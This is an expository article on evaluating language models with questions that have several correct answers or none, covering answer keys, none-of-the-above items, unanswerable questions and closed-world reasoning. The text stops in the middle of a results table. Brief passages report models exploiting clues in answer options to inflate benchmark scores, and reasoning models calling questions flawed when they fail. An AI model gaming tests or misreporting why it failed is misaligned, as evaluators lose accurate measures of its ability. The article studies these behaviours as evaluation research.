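# Questions with several correct answers or none: what they show about language models

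## What a test assumes when every question has one right answer

Large language models (LLMs) produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with recorded answers. In most benchmarks, each question has exactly one right answer, but questions people ask in everyday life can have several or none. For example, a drug may treat several diseases, and a traveller who asks for a direct flight on a given day may find that no airline runs one. A smaller group of tests uses questions like these. Models that score well on ordinary tests often do much worse on them, partly because the ordinary format reveals information that these tests do not.

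Most of these terms come from exam writing. An *item* is a test question together with any options and its *answer key*, which records the answer that earns credit. A *distractor* is a wrong option written to seem plausible. For example, the question "Which of these numbers is prime?" might have the options 21, 27, 29 and 33. The key is 29, and the distractors are 21, 27 and 33, which are odd but divisible by 3. The *answer set* contains every answer that satisfies the question, and the *answer cardinality* is the number of answers in that set. In this example, the answer set contains only 29, so the answer cardinality is one.

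An item can have one right option even when its question has many answers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,500 graduate-level mathematics items, includes one on finding a stationary point of f(x, y) = x² − 4xy + 4y². The options are (0, 0), (2, 2) and "no stationary points". The function equals (x − 2y)², so every point on the line x = 2y is stationary and the question has infinitely many answers, but only (0, 0) is among the options. For a multiple-choice item, then, what matters is how many of the listed options are right.

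### From options to a score

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test without interpreting any prose. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, set out the usual procedure for models whose probabilities are open to inspection. The evaluator gives the model the question and reads off how probable each option is as a continuation. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the score of an option *a* is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question *x* and the tokens before it:

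ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. It gets 1 point if it matches the answer key and 0 if it does not, and the model's accuracy is the average over all questions.

In the cloze layout of a multiple-choice item, the model receives only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option. In the lettered layout, the model sees all the options with letters beside them, and the evaluator scores the letters. Full-text scores favour short options because each extra token lowers the summed log-probability, so evaluators often divide the sum by the option's length.

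Suppose a model, in the lettered layout, gives the letters for 21, 27, 29 and 33 probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.84 going to other continuations. The letter for 29, the right answer, has the highest probability of the four, so the model scores 1, just as it would if that probability were 0.99. Qian and colleagues also consider a finer measure, the right option's share of the total probability on the listed options, which here is 0.08 / 0.16, or one half. But these shares always add up to one, however small the total, so this measure also doesn't show whether the model rates all four options as poor. The raw probability of 0.08 gives some indication of this, though a low value may only mean that the model was likely to write something other than a letter.

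Companies that sell access to closed models often hide these probabilities, so Raimondi and colleagues instruct such models to reply with one of three labels and mark any other reply wrong. A model that replied "none of these" would be marked wrong whatever the reason. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that right-or-wrong marking treats all wrong choices alike and discards what they reveal about the model.

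### Existence and uniqueness

Choosing the top option makes sense only if at least one option is right (*existence*) and at most one is right (*uniqueness*). *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that generates multiple-choice items from a network of facts, combines these assumptions into one rule, ∃! o : Correct(o), or "there is exactly one option o that is correct". Its example of an item that breaks the rule is "Which are prime numbers?" with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5. It counts only 2 and 3 as right, but 5 is also prime. The mistake is harmless in an illustration, but in an answer key it would cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

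Benchmark builders try to ensure that each question has exactly one right answer and that the key marks it. *MAPLE* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, uses an LLM to sort candidate questions into "single", "multiple" and "unsure", and keeps only the first group. Its instructions count a question as "multiple" if several answers hold at once, if the answer has changed over time, or if it depends on the classification in use. Raimondi and colleagues ran eight models on their draft items and looked for items where many models chose the same wrong option, a sign of a faulty key or an ambiguous question. They then reviewed those items by hand. The automatic validator in *KNIGHT* has to report whether exactly one option is *marked* as correct. A question asking for a prime number would pass this check even if three of the options were prime, as long as only one was marked. Human experts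 audited samples of the items separately.

Each assumption gives the test-taker a shortcut. Existence makes elimination valid, because if one of four options must be right and three are wrong, the fourth is right and nobody needs to examine it. Ruling out only two of the four still raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1/4 to 1/2. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much credit models earn in this way. Uniqueness makes it safe to stop early, because once one option passes a proper check, the test-taker doesn't need to read the rest.

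Knowing that one of the options must be correct also helps a solver detect mistakes. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) observed that models tend to solve a multiple-choice item from scratch first, then try again or go through the options one by one if their result is not listed. One of their items asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, which is the gain of the gas alone. None of the ten options has that value, so a solver that could see them could infer that it had made a mistake.

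The same item has a cruder weakness, because 0 is the only option without a unit. To test how much such clues help, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark where guessing yields 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where guessing yields 10%. A model trained this way learns to look for clues in the options, but a model that also sees the question may not use them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a comparison of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, offers evidence that some do. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above what they scored without options, because they used information in the options.

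### One question in three versions

Changing one number in the prime-number item can break the assumptions. Replacing 29 with 39 leaves no prime option, because 39 = 3 × 13. Replacing 21 with 31 instead gives two prime options, 29 and 31.

Two hypothetical solvers, a ranker and a checker, choose among the options in different ways. The ranker has memorized the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12. The less a number resembles the products in those tables, the more likely the ranker rates it to be prime, and it returns the option with the highest rating. The checker divides every option by 2, 3 and 5 and returns each one that none of them divides evenly. Those three divisors are enough because every option is below 49.

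| Options | Answer set | Ranker returns | Checker returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 27, 29, 33 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 21, 27, 39, 33 | empty | 39 | none |
| 31, 27, 29, 33 | 29 and 31 | 29 or 31 | 29 and 31 |

On the original item, both get full marks. The ranker recognizes 21, 27 and 33 from the multiplication tables and returns the remaining number, 29, without dividing it by anything. When 39 replaces 29, the ranker returns 39 in the same way, because 39 lies just outside the tables and so looks most prime. The checker finds the factor 3 and returns nothing. When the list contains both 29 and 31, the ranker has to break a tie and returns only one of the two correct answers.

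A solver that ranks four numbers and picks the first will always return exactly one, even if all four are composite. Ranking them better doesn't change this. To return none or two, the solver needs a standard that each number can pass or fail regardless of the others.

### Ranking and judging

Chandak and colleagues explain that a solver able to judge single options reliably can also pick the right one from a list, by judging each in turn and returning the one that passes. The reverse does not hold, because picking requires a guarantee that one of the options is right, while judging requires being able to reject a wrong answer presented on its own.

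The paper also tested a stricter format, in which the model judges each option separately as true or false and earns the point only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% in this format. That is close to the 52% it scored when it wrote its own answers, and well below its ordinary multiple-choice score. Part of the gap between the strict and ordinary multiple-choice scores comes from the marking. With four options, the model must judge all four correctly to earn the point, so blind guessing succeeds once in sixteen tries instead of once in four.

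In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the items that a model had answered correctly under every ordering of the options. They then asked the model whether each option was true or false and scored each answer separately. On items from MMLU, Meta's LLaMA 3 70B accepted the right option 97% of the time but rejected wrong options only 42% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted the right option 95% of the time and rejected wrong options 73% of the time. These are old models, and a general tendency to answer "yes" may explain some of the effect. But the result shows that a model can choose the right option every time and still accept many of the wrong ones when asked about them individually.

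Sometimes ranking the options is the real task. In the *NBME Item-Writing Guide*, a manual from the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States, Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues (2021) describe a patient with rapidly spreading weakness and ask which of five diagnoses is most likely. The answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, though all five are somewhat likely. The wrong options can be partly right, as long as experts would rank all five on one scale. When a question asks for every true option, the candidate must also decide how true an option has to be to count. Billings and colleagues think candidates often have to guess what cutoff the writer had in mind, and the Board now uses only questions with one best answer. Their objection applies to many questions in medicine and law, but it has little force when the question is which numbers are prime, because a number is either prime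 or not.

### Marking a reply that contains several answers

Once a reply can contain any number of options, one mark no longer describes it. Let A be the answer set and R the set that the model returns. Three measures are in common use:

- *Exact match* is 1 if R = A and 0 otherwise.
- *Precision* is the share of the returned options that are right, |R ∩ A| / |R|.
- *Recall* is the share of the right options that the model returned, |R ∩ A| / |A|.

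For the version with 31, 27, 29 and 33, where A = {29, 31}, some possible replies score as follows.

| Reply | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 29, 33 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 27, 29, 31, 33 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 29, 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

High precision with low recall indicates that a model gives too few answers, and low precision with high recall indicates that it gives too many. Exact match scores both kinds of reply as 0. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, includes a question about securing a mobile application whose correct answers are A and D. The model Gemma 4 answered only D, so exact match gave it 0, although its precision was 1 and its recall was 1/2.

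On an ordinary item, where the key has one option and the model returns one, all three measures are 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, so plain accuracy gives the same information. When A is empty, recall would require division by zero, so such items need a separate marking rule.

### Three abilities behind one mark

The reply "29" to the original item may come from any of three abilities. A solver may be good at *ranking candidates*, so that the best one comes first. It may be good at *judging each candidate*, so that it can accept or reject one without comparing it to the others. Or it may be able to *determine how many answers to return*. A perfect judge can do this by counting the candidates it accepts, but a fallible judge can't rely on that count because it has only degrees of confidence and must choose a cutoff.

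In a single-answer test, the number of right options is always one, so the model doesn't have to work it out. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of "select all that apply" questions with at least two right options each, includes an experiment that partly isolates this ability. Telling the models how many options were right raised exact match from 33.0% to 53.95%, averaged over three models, while precision barely changed, from 84.6% to 83.3%. The models had often selected too few options, and giving them the number corrected much of that. Making them consider the options one by one did not have the same effect, with exact match at 30.5%.

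## Empty answers, missing options and unanswerable questions

The checker in the prime-number example returned nothing for 21, 27, 39 and 33 because it had tested all four numbers and found no primes. Another solver might return nothing because it can't divide, or because a digit in its copy of the list is illegible. The output is the same in all three cases, but only the checker has answered the question.

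To separate the possible reasons, suppose an airport publishes a complete list of its Tuesday departures: Oslo at 08:10, Paris at 11:30 and 16:20, and Rome at 17:45. A model has this list in every row of the table except the last, where it has only the question.

| Case | Question | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | Which flights leave after 20:00? | None. |
| No-valid-option item | When does the Rome flight leave: 08:10, 11:30 or 16:20? | None of these options is right. |
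| Missing information | How many seats are free on the Oslo flight? | The list doesn't include that. |
| False premise | When does the Lima flight leave? | There is no flight to Lima. |
| Answer unknown to the model | When does the Oslo flight leave? | I don't know. |

An *empty answer* is correct when the solver has the facts and nothing satisfies the *constraint*, the condition that an answer must meet. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses questions about square roots of negative numbers and inverses of matrices that have no inverse. It classes them as unanswerable because a formal rule excludes every answer, but the same rule shows that the empty answer is correct. For example, a student asked to find the real numbers whose square is −4 should write "none". If the question allowed complex numbers, the answers would be 2i and −2i.

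A *no-valid-option item* lists only wrong options, whether or not its question has an answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, make such items from research papers on the Arctic by replacing the right option with another wrong one. The question still has an answer in the source paper. Similarly, a traveller who knows that the Rome flight leaves at 17:45 can reject all three times in the table.

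A question has *missing information* when the available facts leave its answer open but one more fact would settle it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) creates such questions by deleting one necessary example from a solvable language puzzle. The reading test SQuAD 2.0 includes questions of this kind, which the accompanying passage doesn't answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) distinguishes them from questions that have no documented, agreed answer, where more context would not help.

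A question with a *false premise* assumes something untrue. An example in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) is "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", and a good reply is that leopards don't have wings. A less clear example, from *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, is "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?" Carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, so the premise is false only if "composed of oxygen" means containing nothing else. A question with missing information or a false premise is called an *unanswerable question*.

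The last row of the table covers questions that are answerable but beyond the model's ability. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could tell such questions from flawed ones. Each model had to give an answer, report that the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or report that the answer was beyond its own ability. The distinction matters because a user can clarify an incomplete question, while a search engine or calculator may help with a hard one. No answer key can record in advance what a particular model doesn't know, so Ren and colleagues counted an answerable question as beyond a model if that model failed to answer it.

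Ren and colleagues scored each kind of report with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On questions of knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, now a generation old, scored 72.0% at identifying flawed questions and 29.0% at identifying the limits of its own knowledge. Models that reason at length did not reliably do better. On mathematical questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B answered slightly more questions correctly than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored 0 at recognizing its own limits, against 84.8% for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason may treat every problem as one they can solve, and so report that the question is flawed when they fail.

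### What "none" asserts

"None" means that no candidate satisfies the constraint C (¬∃x C(x)). A single flight at 20:30 would make it false. "I can't tell" describes the speaker's evidence, and it can be true whether or not such a flight exists. If only one of two people has the list of flights, that person can answer "none" while the other answers "I can't tell", and both can be right.

Confusing an empty answer with an unanswerable question can do harm. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a program that fills in application forms from a student's documents. One form asks whether the student has ever been convicted of a felony. If the student has uploaded no legal documents, the program's search finds nothing, and answering "no" would make a claim about the student's past that the files don't support. The program is instructed to return a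 marker for insufficient context and leave the question to the student. In automated tests it did this for about 15–20% of questions.

Tests often give the same credit to a reply that identifies the problem with a question and one that merely declines to answer. They count any refusal to give a substantive answer as *abstention*, whatever the reason. Under the marking instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, "Leopards don't have wings" is acceptable, but so is an apology and refusal to help. The apology would fit any question, so it provides no evidence that the model noticed the false premise. Wilcox and colleagues let models reject the options only by choosing "I abstain from answering". A model could choose that because it had found every option wrong or because it did not know which was right.

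### Complete lists and open domains

A search that finds nothing justifies the answer "none" only if it would have found any answer that exists. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, made this condition precise for computer databases. For example, an airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse can conclude that flight 103 doesn't fly that route, even though the database doesn't record this explicitly.

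Reiter's main example is a school with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. According to the database, a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. A user asks who does not teach B. The natural answer is c and d, but no entry states that they don't teach B. Under the *open-world assumption*, the program may return only what it can prove from the entries, so it returns the empty set. A user could easily take this to mean that every teacher teaches B, when the program has only failed to prove that any teacher doesn't.

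The *closed-world assumption* fills the gap. If the program can't prove a basic fact P(t) from the database DB, it adds the negation of that fact:

if DB ⊬ P(t), then assume ¬P(t)

The school has 12 possible pairs of teacher and student. Four are in the database, so the program treats the other eight as false and answers c and d. Not having to list negative facts saves a lot of space in practice, because most domains have far more of them than positive ones. But Reiter stresses that the method assumes complete knowledge of the domain. If the school had never found out whether a teaches C, the missing entry would not show that a doesn't.

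The assumption can produce a contradiction. Suppose a database's only entry is that Ann or Ben has the key. The program can't prove that Ann has it, so it assumes that she doesn't, and it does the same for Ben. Together these assumptions contradict the entry. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a consistent *Horn database*, where no entry leaves open which of several positive facts is true.

A source may be complete on one subject and have no information on another. The airport's list covers every departure but no seat numbers, so it supports the answer "none" to a question about flights after 20:00 but only "I can't tell" to one about free seats. In *Query Carefully*, Saxer et al. (2025) wrote 80 unanswerable questions for a biomedical database, some about a column the database lacks and others about a value that doesn't occur in it. The program has no evidence when the column is missing,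 but a missing value is harder to classify. If "malaria" never appears in a hospital's diagnosis column, the number of malaria patients is 0 if the column covers every patient and unknown if it covers only some.

Most questions to language models concern open domains, for which nobody has a complete list. A model that searches the web for companies selling a certain part and finds none can report that it found none, which is a weaker claim than that none exist. Wilcox and colleagues apply the same caution to wrong options. They treat an option as false only if evidence in the source paper contradicts it for the place and time specified in the question, not merely because the paper doesn't mention it.

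A general argument can replace checking a list of cases. Nobody can check every even number above 2, but none of them is prime because each is divisible by 2.

### True replies that mislead

Even a justified "none" can leave the person who asked with a false belief. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) imagines a user asking a university database which students failed the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The program returns the empty set. It then answers "no" when the user asks whether anyone failed, and "zero" when the user asks how many people passed. The user learns only by asking a fourth question that the university didn't offer the course that term. Every reply is correct, but after the first two the user could reasonably think that everyone had passed.

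Kaplan calls an assumption a *presupposition* if every direct answer to the question implies it. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly lessons, since naming any day implies it. If John takes no lessons, no direct answer is correct. A *presumption* is weaker, because one direct answer doesn't imply it. Any positive answer to "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?" implies that the banquet had hard liquor, but "zero" does not. If there was no liquor, "zero" is true. But someone who knew there was no liquor would have had no reason to ask, so a bare "zero" appears to confirm that there was some.

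Whether a question has an empty answer or no answer therefore depends partly on its wording. If an airport has no flights to Lima, "Which flights to Lima leave after 20:00?" has the true answer "none", but "When does the Lima flight leave?" has no true direct answer. The most helpful reply to either question is that the airport has no flights to Lima.

Kaplan built a query program, CO-OP, that gave such replies. When a query returned nothing, CO-OP checked whether any part of it also returned nothing. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", the parts are students, Fs, courses, linguistics, and connected combinations of these, such as linguistics courses. If the database contained no linguistics courses, CO-OP replied, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." The user learns from this that the search was empty and why. The wording also suits an incomplete database, because it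 doesn't imply that no such courses exist.

### Failed presuppositions and the singular "which"

Philosophers disagree about what a failed presupposition does to a statement. In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell held that every statement of the form "the present King of France is so-and-so" is false. In the analysis given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004), "the F is G" combines three claims: there is an F, there is at most one F, and whatever is F is G. In symbols:

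∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → x = y) ∧ Gx)

France has no king, so the existence claim fails and the whole statement is false. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that a speaker who calls the king bald isn't asserting that there is a king. He argued that the king must exist for anything said about him to be true or false. Cohen (2008) explains in *Strawson*, a set of teaching notes, that on this view the sentence is meaningful but its present-day use is neither true nor false. Cohen considers such truth-value gaps the theory's main weakness, because Strawson must explain how a meaningful sentence can fail to be true or false. In *Identifying reference and truth-values*, Strawson (1964) later limited the theory to some cases. It fits a description of what the King of France is like better than a remark that mentions a nonexistent local swimming pool.

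The dispute affects the answer key for a true-or-false question. On Russell's view the correct answer is "false", while Strawson's view requires a third option. On either view, a model that describes the king's hair is wrong.

A third option besides "true" and "false" may be necessary even when all the facts are given. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) describes five patients, three of whom improved. "The patients improved" isn't true, but neither is "the patients didn't improve", and in earlier experiments adults often judged both to be neither completely true nor completely false. "Unknown" would be the wrong label, since the facts are complete. Seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could choose "true", "false" or "neither". On average, they chose "neither" for both statements in only 5% of scenarios, and they called the negative statement false 84%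 of the time. All seven are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

The grammar of an English question can also imply how many answers it has. Kobayashi and Rouillard (2021) consider "Which student arrived late?" in *Lexically triggered uniqueness in wh-questions*. The answer "Alex" is natural, but "Alex and Barb" is odd, because the question presupposes that exactly one student arrived late. Linguists disagree about where this presupposition comes from. Dayal (1996) derives it from a general rule that a question must have a true answer that implies all its other true answers. With a singular noun, each possible answer names one student. "Alex arrived late" doesn't imply "Barb arrived late", so if both students arrived late, no answer satisfies the rule.

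Hirsch and Schwarz (2020) attribute the presupposition to the word "which" itself. Kobayashi and Rouillard support this view with evidence from Brazilian Portuguese, which has two words for "which". For many speakers, a question with *qual* and a singular noun requires a single answer, while the same question with *que* also allows an answer like "Alex and Barb". A rule that applied to all questions would not by itself explain this difference.

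The wording "Which of these numbers is prime?" leads an English reader to expect one prime. If a test writer replaces the only prime, 29, with 39 and keeps the wording, the question has no correct option and falsely presupposes that there is one. A model that still picks a number may be relying partly on the grammar. "Which of these numbers, if any, are prime?" avoids the presupposition.

### When more than one answer seems right

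If two flights go to Paris on Tuesday, the question "Which flights go to Paris on Tuesday?" has two true answers, and a complete reply gives both. Several other kinds of question seem to have more than one answer but call for a different reply.

Some questions need only one example as an answer. Xiang (2022), in *Relativized Exhaustivity*, contrasts "Who went to the party?" with "Where can we get coffee?" If John and Mary both went to the party, the reply "John" wrongly suggests that nobody else did. But naming one nearby café fully answers the coffee question, even if there are three. Xiang argues that the word "can" makes this reading available, and rejects the view that it comes only from the speaker's purpose. Purpose also matters, though. If Alice needs one signature and asks who can sign a document, one name is enough, but if she wants to learn the regulations, she needs every name.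 A test that measures recall on such a question would penalize a good reply that gives only one example, so the question should specify "name one" or "list all".

An *ambiguous question* has several readings, each with its own answer. Zhang (2026), who corrected a benchmark about long documents in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, found a question about a company's "total debt". The company's accounts listed short-term borrowings, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately, and the total depended on which of them counted. The model should state which reading it uses or ask which one the user means, since listing every possible total would not answer the question. Zhang reworded the question to specify "all debt plus all lease liabilities", but this raised a new doubt about $41 million of borrowings that appeared only in a note. The final version names the lines of the balance sheet to add up.

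Other answers change over time. The number of countries using the euro rose from 20 to 21 when Bulgaria joined in January 2026. The question has one correct answer on any given date, so "20 and 21" is never correct. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that classes both outdated and ambiguous questions as unanswerable. That is reasonable for a model that can't check the date, but a model with a search engine can often find the current answer.

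A reply with several candidates may also express doubt about a single fact. In another of Reiter's examples, everyone is in one of two cities, and the database doesn't record which city a person called c is in. It supports only the answer that c is in one or the other. c is in only one of them, whereas both Paris flights exist.

*MAPLE* leaves out questions with several correct answers because a model whose answer differs from the key may not have learned the fact, or may have learned it but given another valid answer. A test that includes such questions needs a key that lists every valid answer.

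### Two keys for the same kind of question

The original MMLongBench-Doc shows how easily benchmark writers confuse "none" with "I can't tell". It has 1,082 questions about 135 PDF documents, and Zhang counted 287 that begin with "how many". The key gives 0 for 14 of these, which ask about things that are absent, such as tigers or airplanes. It gives "Not answerable" for 56 others, although some have essentially the same form. For one brochure, the key gives 0 for the dogs and the cats on page 17 but "Not answerable" for the people wearing sunglasses on page 5, even though it gives 2 for the people wearing scarves on that page. A model that reads the document correctly can therefore lose credit for answering "none" where the key says "Not answerable", or for declining to answer where the key says 0.

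Zhang's rule for accepting an empty answer depends on what exactly is missing. The place or object that the question asks about must exist, and the thing to count must be verifiably absent from it. A street photograph shows three cars, a box truck and no bicycle, so "none" is a correct reading of the photograph. In four situations the key must stay "Not answerable":

- The place doesn't exist, as when a question asks about pages 200–205 of a shorter document. This is a false premise.
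- The subject never appears in the document, as with Beijing in a survey of media use in Nepal. The survey contains no evidence about Beijing.
- The question asks what is absent without limiting the candidates, as with the signal icons that can't be found in a phone's status bar. Nobody has a complete list of possible icons.
- The set has too few members but isn't empty. One question asks for "another two companies" when only one more contact has a phone number.

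The rule is close to Reiter's condition, because a photograph is a complete record of what is visible in it and a survey of Nepal is not a record of Beijing. The boundary is less clear for another of Zhang's examples, a microwave in a dishwasher manual. The manual is a complete record of its own pages, so 0 would be the correct answer to a question about how many microwaves its pictures show.

Zhang also requires a program to confirm that the answer set is empty before anyone changes the key. The question about two companies had passed two rounds of review with an apparently empty answer set before such a check found one member. Without the check, the benchmark would have kept accepting a wrong answer, and the scores would not have revealed the error.

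Zhang reviewed all 208 questions with the key "Not answerable" and changed the key for 14 of them. These are separate from the 14 questions whose key was already 0. The new key accepts "Not answerable", "0" or "none". Models no longer lose points for a true reply, but these questions also no longer test whether a model can distinguish an empty set from missing information. For the photograph without a bicycle, "none" is the better answer, and a stricter key would accept only that.

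Where the answer key still lists only "Not answerable", a model earns credit for declining but loses it if it then offers the nearest figure. A reply that there is only one other company might therefore be marked wrong, even though it corrects the user's mistake as Kaplan recommended. The revised key probably still contains errors, because Zhang mainly checked questions that one system had answered confidently without earning credit, and did not finish checking those that ask for counts or lists.

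## Replacing the right answer with "none of the above"

A test builder can turn an ordinary item into a test of rejection without writing any new content. The builder deletes the right option, prints "none of the above" in the list and makes that the key. The question and the wrong options stay the same. A printed choice of this kind is a *none option*. It can also replace a wrong option, which makes a very different item:

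| Version | Options | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21, 27, 29, 33 | 29 |
| None option as the answer | 21, 27, 33, none of the above | none of the above |
| None option as a distractor | 21, 29, 33, none of the above | 29 |

A solver has to reject all three numbers when "none of the above" is the correct answer, but only has to find 29, as before, when it is a distractor. A fair test needs both versions, because a model that always chose "none of the above" would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

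Exactly one option is still right, so the solver can still find it by elimination but can no longer recognize it on sight. Whether "none of the above" is right depends entirely on the other options. The ranker from the earlier example can rate only numbers, so it cannot rate this option. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes a different test, which removes the right option without adding a none option, creating a no-valid-option item.

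### Results on general benchmarks

Most of the published results date from 2025 and concern models that are now old. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on all three versions of MMLU. GPT-4o first picked out the questions that suit the substitution, meaning those with one exact answer and options that don't form a sequence. The models reasoned step by step before choosing. Their average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% with "none of the above" as a wrong option and 35.0% with it as the right answer.

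Even DeepSeek-V3, which scored highest when "none of the above" was the correct answer, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The losses were much smaller in mathematics than in subjects like business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that this is because a solver in mathematics calculates the answer first and then sees that it isn't listed, while an ethics question requires comparing the merits of the options.

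In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" and told the models to reply with a letter only. They tested 16 models on MMLU and on a private collection of Spanish university entrance questions, each in English and Spanish. As a share of the original accuracy, the average drop was 57% on MMLU in English and 50% on the private questions. On MMLU in English, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. A 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell less, from 72% to 60%.

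A third study reports a much smaller loss. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, modified six benchmarks and found that the accuracy of 18 open-weight models fell by 12.1 points on average. However, they replaced a randomly chosen option, so with four options the none option was the answer in only about a quarter of the modified items. The same mixture can be worked out from the averages that Tam and colleagues report:

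¼ × 35.0% + ¾ × 67.4% = 59.3%

That is 14.5 points below the original 73.8%, so the two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest.

Elhady and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step reasoning reduces the loss. On MMLU and two of its variants, models lost an average of 5.6 points without reasoning and 5.2 points with it. Two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned. Training a model to reason may therefore help more than asking an ordinary model to do so, though two models are weak evidence.

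### Results on medical questions

In medicine, a wrong answer key is a serious risk, because several treatments may be acceptable. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked every modified question and confirmed the new key for 68. Six models answered both versions of those 68, reasoning step by step.

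| Model | Original | None option as the answer | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Accuracy fell least for the two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The estimates are imprecise because the test had so few questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. Bedi and colleagues also included no questions where "none of the above" was a wrong answer, so their test can't distinguish a model that is good at rejecting wrong options from one that tends to choose "none of the above".

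A larger study of newer models, *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), made the same substitution in 2,382 items from four sets of clinical questions. It tested 23 models and model versions, none of which could reason before answering. Eleven were LLMs, and the other 12 were decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. The best known of these is Jev, from TypeSafe AI.

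Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3.8-27B went from 78.6% to 68.4%, Gemma 4 31B from 82.3% to 65.9%, and the newer of two Jev versions from 77.7% to 66.3%. Among the leading models, the medical model Baichuan-M3-235B fell the most, by 21 points. These losses are smaller than those of the four ordinary models that Bedi and colleagues tested, even though those four could reason before answering. Newer models may be better at this, but the questions also differed from those Bedi and colleagues used, and no clinician checked the 2,382 items one by one.

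A model that never knew the right answer has little basis for noticing that it is missing. Du and colleagues therefore also scored each model only on the items it had first answered correctly. On these items, Jev chose the none option 71.0% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 70.5%. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a medical test that restricts its items in the same way to separate failures of reasoning from gaps in knowledge. The separation is imperfect because some first answers are lucky guesses. If Jev knew some answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, lucky guesses would make up about a tenth of its right answers. That is too few to explain all of its failures, which occurred on 29% of these items, although there would be more lucky guesses if Jev could first rule out one or two options.

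### Choosing "none" too often

A model can make the opposite mistake and choose the none option when the right answer is on the list. The *false-abstention rate* is the share of items with a valid answer on which a model declines to answer or says "none". The *false-answer rate* is the share of items with no valid answer on which it gives a substantive answer anyway.

Eltahir and colleagues measured both on QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages. They included "none of these" as an option on every item and removed the right answer from 40% of the items. The models answered with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum.

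| Model | False-answer rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 18.0% |
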